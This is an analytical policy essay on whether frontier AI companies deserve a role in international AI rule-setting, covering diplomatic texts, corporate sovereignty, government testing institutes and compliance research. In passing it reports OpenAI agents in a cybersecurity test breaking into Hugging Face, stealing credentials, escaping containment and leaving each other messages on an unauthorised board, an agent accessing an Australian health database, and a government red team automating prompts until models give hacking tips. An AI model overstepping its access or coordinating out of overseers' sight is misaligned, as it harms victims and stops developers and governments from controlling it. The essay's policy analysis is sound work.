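The November text is clearly weaker than the September text on testing, access and institutions. It omits the word "mandatory" and evaluators' claim to sufficient access, and it replaces the proposed institution with a network that already exists. It goes further on shutdown, whistleblowers and damage, on which the September text has nothing specific.

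Another difference between the two texts is that in November the companies made promises of their own. In September the leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing, which required nothing of the leaders and bound no company. People usually choose their words more carefully when they have to keep the promise, and a hedged promise from OpenAI may be worth more than a firm demand from a government that has no power over it. The clause on shutdown during training shows the advantage of having companies sign, because only a developer can build that mechanism and governments acting alone could merely have asked for it.

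The companies may have weakened the rest of the text, but others may have done so too. The phrase about "existing practices and arrangements" seems to come from someone who wanted to keep arrangements they already had. That fits the large developers well, but it also fits some governments, whose testing institutes have agreements with developers and might not want a newcomer to disturb them. France, the host, had not joined the September call, so it may have wanted a milder text whether or not any company took part. The American participants may also have influenced the text, even though they didn't sign it.

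Milder wording seems to have attracted a few governments. Britain, France and Japan did not back the September call but signed the November text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, so he had a reason to support a text that both governments and companies could accept. But fifteen of the twenty countries behind the September call, including Germany, Spain, Singapore and Kenya, are not on the November list. Some may not have been invited, and others may sign later. Without most of the earlier supporters, the softer text is hard to justify by its breadth of support alone.

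The most plausible reading is that company signatures softened the clause on outside evaluation, where the developers had the most to lose, and made the shutdown clause possible. It is harder to blame the companies for the disappearance of the international institution, because Amodei and Altman had both asked the Security Council for common standards in September, while the US government had rejected global governance outright. The drafts would settle much of this. If an early version required mandatory testing and the word "mandatory" was removed after a developer commented, then the companies weakened the text, but they had no need to if France never included the word.

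## Are technology companies treated as sovereigns in diplomacy?

When OpenAI and Norway signed the same text in Paris, a company seemed to be dealing with a government as an equal. Writers who call technology companies the new sovereigns may mean that the companies have power like a state's, that governments treat them like states, or that governments ought to. These claims need different evidence. A company can be very powerful without any ambassador visiting it, and a government may send an ambassador to a company simply because it wants something. Only the third claim, if true, would give companies a right to a seat in international rule-setting, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

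### The parts of sovereignty

A sovereign state has a territory, a population, the authority to coerce that population, and recognition from other states. If it is a democracy, it also has a mandate from the public. OpenAI has very little of this. Its offices and data centres are on land under the jurisdiction of states. It cannot tax or arrest anybody. Its harshest penalty is to close an account, and the customer can then switch to Anthropic or Google.

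Population seems a more promising basis for comparing companies to states. Eichensehr points out in *Digital Switzerlands* (2019) that Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in 2018, more than the population of China, but she concedes that companies have much more limited power over their users than governments have over the people on their territory.

No government recognises a company as a state. Eichensehr, a law professor, finds that technology companies have none of the four kinds of sovereignty that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished: recognition by other states, freedom from outside authority, effective control at home, and control over what crosses the border. Krasner thought that very few states had ever had all four, so a state can evidently lack one or two. A frontier AI developer comes closest to having control over borders, since it chooses the countries where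 it offers its models, but its home state can intervene in that choice.

The public does not elect OpenAI's board. Facebook let its users vote on some policies in 2009, but few took part and the company soon stopped holding votes. Users can leave a company much more easily than citizens can emigrate, though Eichensehr observes that it is hard to leave all the big technology companies at once.

### Bremmer's technopolar order

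Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes the best-known case for the companies' power. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that the internet could end the order of sovereign states that began with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. He calls the order that may replace it "technopolar". Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defines this as an order in which the largest technology companies rival states and influence comes from control of data, algorithms and servers instead of land and armies. The companies make the rules in digital spaces, where people spend more and more of their lives, and own infrastructure that governments need, such as cloud services and payment systems.

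Bremmer applied the idea to AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another developer, Inflection AI. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that models improve faster than governments can legislate, and that outside China a few companies decide what models can do and who may use them. They conclude that rules excluding "the real agents of AI power" will fail, so companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. But Bremmer and Suleyman, the most prominent advocates of the technopolar thesis, want companies included because they are useful, and would not give them the rights of states, which act on behalf of their citizens. States would keep a final veto, and some decisions would belong to governments alone.

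Bremmer and Suleyman also predicted that, for at least the next few years, a handful of companies would largely determine the course of AI, whatever policymakers in Washington or Brussels did. Less than three years later, the US government took two frontier models off the market. Bremmer had already revised his view by then. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, which he wrote for GZERO Media in May 2025, describes governments regaining ground through export controls and industrial policy, while some technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state tried to take it over. If state and corporate power are merging in the United States, a seat for an American company would add less to what the US government already brings.

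Daugirdas rejects the idea that corporations are the new sovereigns. She is describing who is in charge, not stating a preference. Her examples include China's crackdown on its technology companies, which cut their value by a trillion dollars in 2021, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules" because Congress does.

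*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), an academic forum on technology billionaires, includes conflicting views of how they and their companies relate to the state. Maha Rafi Atal thinks the billionaires want to be sovereigns with their own territory and use the state to achieve this. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler think something closer to the reverse, that rivalry between the United States and China has turned technology companies into instruments of national strategy.

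Daniel Drezner adds that companies don't last. None of the ten largest by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, whereas 80% of the largest economies were. Inflection AI was prominent for even less time. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff seven months after he argued that companies should sign international agreements. Inflection still signed the Seoul pledge, but was among the companies that failed to deliver a framework. States also break commitments, but they usually still exist afterwards, so others can complain to them.

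### Microsoft's "Digital Switzerland"

In a 2017 speech, Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed a Digital Geneva Convention and said that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr takes this to claim both that companies are on a par with governments and that they are neutral between them.

The first claim has some merit. In 2014, a group of companies that included Cisco and Microsoft removed spying tools that they had traced to Chinese intelligence from more than 43,000 machines, without police involvement. Microsoft has also repeatedly asked American courts for permission to shut down botnets, networks of computers that criminals control remotely, and then shut them down. Eichensehr argues that asking a judge doesn't make Microsoft less like a state, because the US government goes to court for the same purpose. But unlike Microsoft, the US government can change the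 law the judge applies.

The convention was never adopted, but Microsoft continued to act somewhat like a state in diplomacy. In 2018 it led a group of companies in signing the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a promise not to help any government launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. It had also proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to determine which state was behind an attack, with company experts among its members. In 2020 it opened an office in New York that does some of the work of a state's mission to the United Nations but has no vote there.

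Neutrality made commercial sense for companies that earned much of their money abroad. In 2016 Apple refused to write code that would let the FBI into a locked iPhone, arguing that other governments would then demand the same. Frontier AI developers are in a weaker position to claim neutrality. Eichensehr thought a company could be a Digital Switzerland only if it stayed independent of its own government. Taggart and Schindler describe Stargate, the $500 billion OpenAI project that Sam Altman helped launch at the White House in January 2025, as a way to give countries allied with the United States access to advanced AI and American chips. Even a developer that wants to be neutral cannot be if it has to cut off every foreigner when its government orders it to.

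### Control without legitimacy

In 2020 Apple and Google designed a Covid-19 contact-tracing system that prevented health authorities from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted the companies' terms. France found them too restrictive and built its own app. Roberts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, uses the case to distinguish control from authority, which he defines as legitimate control. The companies had control, but it is less clear who had agreed to it.

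Roberts looks for that agreement in two places:

- **Input legitimacy** comes from how somebody makes a decision. The people it affects have a say in it, for instance through elections, or can at least see how it came about and hold the decision-maker to account.
- **Output legitimacy** comes from results. The decision meets public needs or protects people's rights.

A tax that an elected parliament passes has input legitimacy even if it works badly. An unelected central bank can claim output legitimacy if it keeps prices stable.

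Roberts finds that the big technology companies have little input legitimacy for their control of AI. Users accept the terms and conditions, but often because the alternatives are poor or switching is difficult. Some of the people most affected aren't users. For example, the police may choose software that then marks a man as a likely offender, though he never agreed to its use. Companies have asked the public how their models should behave, but generally on a small scale and without inviting questions about the business itself.

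The companies do better on output. Their products have improved education and health care, but have also contributed to biased hiring and the spread of disinformation. Popularity doesn't settle the matter, because a company can subsidise a service until its rivals are gone and then change the terms. Roberts concludes that these companies are only *quasi-sovereigns* because they exercise powers like a state's without the public consent that would justify them.

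Roberts's argument is persuasive about companies but perhaps credits states with too much legitimacy. Roberts accepts that authoritarian governments can base their claim to legitimacy on results, as part of a wider social contract with their citizens. Such a contract is more plausible in Norway than in North Korea, yet both have seats in the UN General Assembly, because states get their seats through recognition, with little inquiry into whether their citizens consent. Roberts's remedies, outside audits and disclosure, would make companies more legitimate without giving them a seat.

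### Ambassadors to technology companies

Denmark came closest to treating companies as countries. In 2017 it appointed Casper Klynge, its ambassador to Indonesia, as the world's first technology ambassador, with an office in Silicon Valley. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, said that the companies "have become a type of new nations". In *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'*, Vanian (2017) saw the plan as a sign that countries were beginning to treat technology companies like nation states. Klynge said that the top firms had more global influence than many countries, according to SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017).

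Others took similar steps. France named an ambassador for digital affairs later that year, Britain appointed a technology envoy to the United States in 2020, and the European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022.

An ordinary ambassador presents credentials to a head of state, and the host country owes the embassy protection. Klynge had no credentials to present at Google, and only the United States could give him diplomatic protection. Denmark also kept its embassy in Washington. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs later moved the ambassador's base to Copenhagen, partly to work more closely with other EU members and in multilateral forums, according to its *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*. Part of the job is now to talk to other governments about technology companies. The present ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, represents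 Denmark both to the industry and in global governance forums, according to the ministry's *Meet the Ambassador*.

Leaders sometimes grant companies status informally. Bronwen Maddox, director of the London think tank Chatham House, remarked on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewing Elon Musk during Britain's 2023 AI summit as if Musk were the one with the answers. She warned that such scenes hide how much governments still decide, for example by controlling chip exports or shutting down the internet, as Indian authorities often do.

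### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the best modern evidence that a company can have power like a state's. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX sent Starlink satellite internet terminals that kept Ukraine's government and army online.

Accounts of what Musk did next differ. Bremmer writes that he refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces. In the forum by Atal and colleagues, Alina Utrata writes that he disabled access to thwart a planned Ukrainian counteroffensive. Most suppliers are free to decline a new request, but cutting off an army is a military decision. In either case, neither Ukraine nor the Pentagon could overrule him. Erin Lockwood, another contributor, quotes a senior US defence official who recalled that "it wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which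 gave it some of the leverage it had lacked.

Starlink also needs a licence in each country where it operates. Lockwood describes how the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a Gambian minister to approve one, under threat of cuts to American aid. Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa all restricted the service in 2024. Although Starlink could refuse a request from an army at war, it still needed the Gambia's permission to operate there and relied on US diplomats to get it.

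An AI company could use the same kind of power against a country whose hospitals or ministries depended on its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content rules.

### Agreements between AI companies and governments

AI companies now make agreements with national governments. Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, neither of them legally binding. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI also offers governments help with building data centres and adapting ChatGPT to local needs. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. Governments make similar announcements with carmakers, so a minister and a chief executive signing a document together does not in itself mean that the company is being treated as a sovereign, even if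 it can look like the conclusion of a treaty.

The programme isn't independent diplomacy either, since OpenAI runs it in coordination with the US government. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* lists infrastructure partnerships, along with export controls and bans on foreign platforms, among the ways states are asserting control over AI.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested these relationships. British users lost access along with everyone else, despite their government's memorandum. Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026) reported that within days the European Union was in talks with the US government about a special arrangement for access to the models. In Computerworld's *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model til at* (2026), Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, said the lesson for Danes was that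 AI is a geopolitical piece they don't own rather than a product they buy.

### The East India Company

Atal notes that both European and Asian states treated the chartered trading companies of early modern Europe as sovereign. Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company its charter in 1600. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose army the company had beaten the year before, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It went on to make laws, punish criminals, conduct diplomacy and wage war, an arrangement Adam Smith called a "strange absurdity".

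| Part of sovereignty | East India Company, about 1800 | Frontier AI company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Bengal and other large parts of India | None |
| Population | Millions of subjects who paid it taxes | Users who can leave, and others whom its models affect |
| Coercive authority | Courts, prisons and an army | Closing accounts and withdrawing models |
| Recognition | Treaties with Indian rulers | Envoys, memoranda and joint declarations |
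| Public mandate | None from the people it ruled | None |

Britain took these powers back in stages. Parliament imposed some supervision in 1773, after the company had needed a government loan, and created a board to oversee its political affairs in 1784. It ended most of the company's trade monopoly in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's rule in India in 1858. The company's treaties gave it no right to keep its powers, and Parliament did not consult the rulers who had signed them.

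Britain eventually brought the East India Company under state control even though the company had its own army, so a home state can presumably do the same to an AI company. But the process took 85 years, and Parliament acted most decisively after a famine that killed millions in Bengal and a rebellion across northern India in 1857. Even if states prevail in the end, a company can do a lot of damage before then.

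The comparison with the East India Company fails in two places. The Company held its powers under a charter that came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular occasion to change the terms. Frontier AI companies have no charter to renew, so no deadline prompts their governments to act. British officials could also take over a province by replacing the people who ran it, whereas a government that seized a frontier model would still need engineers who understood it and could not recover copies that had already spread. But the transfer of power to the British state did not give Indians a vote, and people abroad who use an American model might likewise find that stronger control by Washington gives them no more say.

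### A right or a convenience

Diplomatic attention to a company such as Microsoft does not show that it has a right to help make rules. To take an extreme case, governments negotiate with kidnappers who hold something they want, and nobody concludes that kidnappers should help write the criminal law. Denmark sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley because decisions there affected Danes, which would have been an equally sensible reason to talk to the companies if they had no claim to take part in making rules.

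Companies' usefulness may still be enough to justify giving them seats, since the argument is that their participation would improve the rules, not that they have a right to participate. Diplomatic practice supports a modest version of this argument. Diplomats evidently learn or obtain things from companies that they can't get from governments, but they have done so by visiting companies and signing non-binding papers. Denmark, for example, has not had to let Google draft Danish law. This is decent evidence for letting companies speak, but very little evidence for letting them draft rules or vote on them.

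Diplomatic treatment would be stronger evidence of a company's sovereignty if a government relied on the company's promise against the wishes of its home state, and the company kept the promise. When Europeans lost access to Fable 5, their officials raised the matter with the US government.

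## What companies know that governments do not

Part of premise 3 is that companies' knowledge of their models makes for better rules. Suppose governments want a rule that developers must stop training any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. They would need to know whether a model is close to having that ability, whether the developer's safeguards would hold, whether anything similar has already happened, and what the developer would lose by stopping. The developer can answer these questions about itself more easily than anyone else can. But a government can also test models, compel disclosure or hire the company's former employees.

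| Knowledge | By testing | By compulsion | By hiring | Main source for governments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Yes, with access | Yes, if the law covers unreleased models | Yes, but it soon goes out of date | Goodwill, plus pressure from the home state |
| How training and safeguards work | Safeguards partly, training hardly | Yes, through documents and interviews | Yes, in general terms | Hiring and goodwill |
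| What incidents have occurred | No | Yes, if the law's definition fits the incident | Rarely | Goodwill, victims and journalists |
| What a rule would cost | No | Partly, through accounts and records | Partly, through informed estimates | Probably the companies' own estimates |

A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to overstate its cost. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the milder law that followed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Officials relying on the company's advice would have heard very different views in 2024 and 2026.

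### What the British testing institute can find out

The UK AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak announced at the Bletchley summit in 2023, is the best evidence that a government can build its own expertise. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, staff below senior level earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

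Hiring also moves knowledge out of government. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency.

Government testers sometimes learn things about a model that its developer does not know. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, asks a model for dangerous information. When the model refuses, an algorithm sends it thousands of prompts until one gets through. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

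Testing is less effective at showing the most a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's hacking ability, because the result depends on how much computing power the testers use. OpenAI plans to spend more than 500 times the institute's annual budget on computing in 2026, although the institute also has priority access to public supercomputers.

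Testers also learn little about how a company made the model. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps companies explain their safety methods but not how they train their models. The institute still knows enough to contradict reassuring claims. In November 2026 it found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

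### Access before release

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to change that. Companies promised access at Bletchley, but by late April 2024 three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing had not provided it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. AI Safety Newsletter names the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had given the institute a model before release. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

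The institute was more positive that spring, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies and one completed test of an unreleased frontier model. But in March 2025 Google, which had the best early record of giving the institute access before release, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without doing so.

Access had improved by April 2026, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But on 24 September, the day after Altman and Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for common standards, Politico reported that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan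 Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another explanation, "Because they're American companies".

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The administration withdrew its request after 17 days, and *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that developers can again share models early. The White House had requested the interruption, so giving OpenAI or Anthropic a seat in an international forum would not have ended it.

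The US government gets early access to models more easily than the UK government does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to provide it in August 2024 (Axios, *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, 2024), and Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026 (Olson, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, 2026). June's executive order called for access up to 30 days before release. Yet the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. US intelligence agencies may have further expertise, but judging by the two countries' institutes, the UK has more people to test the models.

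Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 governments agreed to link such bodies in an international network. Several of them use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, but it doesn't give them the same access to models. Unless a developer grants earlier access, an institute in Singapore or Canada can test a model only after its public release.

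### Stronger models inside the companies

Testing before release applies only to models that a company plans to release. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often using versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones. They also think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

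Axios reported that by November Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The companies' advantage in knowledge is clearest with unreleased models. A government that studies the public models and sets a limit slightly above them may choose a level that two companies have already passed. If companies stop releasing their best models, officials will learn less each year from arrangements tied to release, however good the testers are.

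A law can cover internal models. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The word "any" weakens this requirement. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report their assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. They also note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, so a finding that matters for national security could stay with state officials.

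### Who knew about the July break-in

Hugging Face itself was the first organisation to understand that something was wrong there in July. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and reports by Fortune (2026) and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
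| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 9 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face has detected the attack, and tells the public and law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 16 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face to ask whether it is affected itself |
| 19 July | OpenAI links a breach of its own systems to its cybersecurity tests |
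| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, and realises that both companies are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Law enforcement heard about the attack from the victim, and the public learned who was responsible from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have privately warned some officials before the announcement. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Six weeks later, the chair of the British science committee, relying on what "has been widely reported", wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed.

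California had a reporting law, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain that laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would often need a report to find out whether those conditions apply.

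The most detailed outside account also depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, a period that excluded the warning signs in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had responded.

The Center on International Cooperation notes that on 23 September, while the Security Council was discussing frontier AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The disclosure gave other governments reason to wonder what else they had missed.

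### Does knowledge justify a seat?

The argument from knowledge to a seat runs as follows:

1. Rule-makers need knowledge about frontier models.
2. Companies have that knowledge.
3. So companies need a seat where governments make the rules.

The first premise is true of most technical rules. California's legislators defined a critical safety incident in 2025, and the definition didn't cover the July break-in. But some rules need much less inside knowledge. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, doesn't depend on how any particular model works, although checking compliance might.

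Even people who want to restrain the companies tend to accept the second premise. Three US lawmakers who urged frontier developers to agree on a safety pact wrote that the developers "have the technical expertise", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. But OpenAI did not know in mid-July that its agents had attacked another company, so including OpenAI in rule-setting could not have told a government about the attack any sooner. A company may also know little more than officials do about its rivals' unreleased models. Rule-makers would therefore need information from every frontier developer, including those not invited to take part.

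The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A drug company knows far more about its new drug than the regulator does, and the law makes it hand over its trial results without giving it a vote on approval. Governments could likewise require AI developers to disclose test results, report incidents and send engineers to testify. The European Union can already demand information from them. A duty to disclose also covers companies that would decline an invitation to a forum.

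The best reply is that officials who compel disclosure get answers only to the questions they know to ask. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the break-in, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). He could write them because the incident was already public. In June, hardly any legislator would have thought to ask whether agents in a cybersecurity test were leaving each other messages on an unauthorised board. An engineer present when officials were drafting the definition of an incident might have told them that it left out the kind of failure she worried about most.

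Governments can partly meet this objection by asking broader questions. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harmed nobody. Regulators could then adjust the reporting requirement as they learned more, and investigate when a report gave too little information. Former employees, such as those at the British institute, can help choose the questions. Current employees may speak up too. More than 1,100 staff and executives at leading AI companies have called for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

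A broad duty also has a weakness, because a company's lawyers can argue that almost anything was expected. In conversation, an official can follow up a vague answer on the spot. But a seat on a drafting committee lets a company share what it knows without requiring it to. In June, an OpenAI representative on such a committee could have mentioned the irregular activity the company had detected in May, or kept quiet about it.

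The reply therefore supports regular contact between companies' engineers and the officials who draft rules, alongside a legal duty to disclose, but it does not support giving companies a vote. The reply may also justify letting engineers propose wording for technical passages that take the same expertise to write as to carry out, such as instructions for running a test.

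## Do companies comply better with rules they helped write?

Premise 3 also includes a claim about motive, that companies follow rules more faithfully when they helped write them. If that is true, it could be worth giving a seat even to a company with no knowledge to contribute.

Suppose 90% of companies obey a rule they helped write, and 60% obey one that officials wrote alone. The co-written rule may be more practical. Officials working alone might give developers a week to test a new model for hacking ability when a proper test takes three, a mistake that a company's engineers would have corrected. The companies may also regard the process as fair, so that a company that made its case and lost still feels bound by the result when nobody is checking. Or the rule may require less, because the companies negotiated it down to little more than they were already doing.

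Whether companies should have a seat in rule-setting depends on which explanation is right. If they comply because the rule fits their work better, officials can achieve that fit by consulting engineers, without letting any company sign or vote. If they comply because the rule is lenient, their compliance is no gain. Only if they comply because they feel fairly treated is there a case for giving them a say over the text, and even then a proper hearing might be enough.

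### Why compliance rates mislead

A minister who looked only at compliance could choose a rule that gives less protection. In a hypothetical case, officials write a strict rule that would reduce a risk by 10 units if every company obeyed it, but only 60% do, so the risk falls by 6 units. Companies help write a milder rule that would reduce the same risk by 5 units if they all obeyed it, and 90% do, so the risk falls by 4.5 units, a quarter less than under the strict rule.

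A rule's effect is its strictness multiplied by its compliance rate. At 90% compliance, the co-written rule would have to require about 6.7 units to match the strict one. A rule that requires only 5 can't match it even if every company complies.

The calculation treats each company's compliance as equally useful, which is reasonable for something like incident reports but less so for a danger that a single company can cause. If one stolen model is enough to help somebody build a weapon, a modest security rule that every developer follows may protect people better than a strict one that four in ten ignore. High compliance is then worth more than the calculation implies, provided the modest rule is strict enough to prevent theft.

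### Students who voted for a fine

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules that they wrote themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite both findings but point out that people who choose a rule may differ from people who don't. A village that manages to agree on irrigation rules may have cooperative farmers who would have obeyed anybody's rules.

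Their experiment avoids this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for money. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the other player did.

After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer counted the votes. In others it ignored them and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned which had happened and then played ten more rounds. The researchers could therefore compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group chose it and others because the computer did.

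In the first round after the vote, 72% of players cooperated where the group had chosen the fine and 50% where the computer had imposed it. This was partly because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more cooperative anyway. But the gap remained among supporters, at 82% and 58%. Among players who had voted against the fine, the figures were 41% and 42%, so having a vote made no difference to the losing side at first. Opponents did cooperate more for a few middle rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this didn't last.

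The fine was identical in both cases, so neither a better fit nor a more lenient rule can explain the result. This is good evidence that taking part in a decision can itself change behaviour. If the ratio among supporters held for companies, which is a generous assumption, a co-written rule could require about 30% less than an imposed one and still achieve as much.

However, the fine raised cooperation more than the vote did. When the computer imposed a fine, 50% cooperated, compared with 15% when it did not. After allowing for the mix of supporters and opponents, the researchers estimated that the fine raised cooperation by 36 percentage points and that having chosen it added another 14.

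The effect may also depend on the kind of rule. With the fine in place, cooperating paid more only for a player who was about 94% sure that the other would cooperate too, so a vote that made players more confident in each other could matter a great deal. *The Democracy Effect*, a later reanalysis, confirms the result in the 2010 data but finds no such effect in an experiment where people did a real task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. If voting works by raising mutual confidence, participation should help most with a promise to pause development, which companies hesitate to keep unless their rivals do, and less with a duty to report incidents, which a company can fulfil whatever its rivals do.

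Students playing for about $25 differ greatly from companies with billions at stake. The students also voted on a rule that protected them, whereas much of the benefit of a rule on frontier AI goes to people outside the industry. A company may feel less ownership of a rule when it bears the burden of making others safer.

### The chemical industry's code

In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after several accidents, above all the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

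The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount, so each company set its own target. Companies also assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

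*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers had figures for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, both members and non-members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

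Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. They improved more slowly according to one statistical method, but there was no significant difference under another that allows for lasting differences between firms. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, perhaps because membership shielded them from some scrutiny.

Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Without the comparison with non-members, an observer might well have wrongly credited the members' large improvement to their adoption of their own code.

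The study measures pollution, not whether companies followed the codes. A company could have followed every code and still polluted as before, since it chose its own target. The Seoul pledge has much the same problem, because each company chooses its own risk thresholds. The companies also differed in ways the data may have missed. For instance, if members reported their early emissions more honestly than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier by comparison than they really were.

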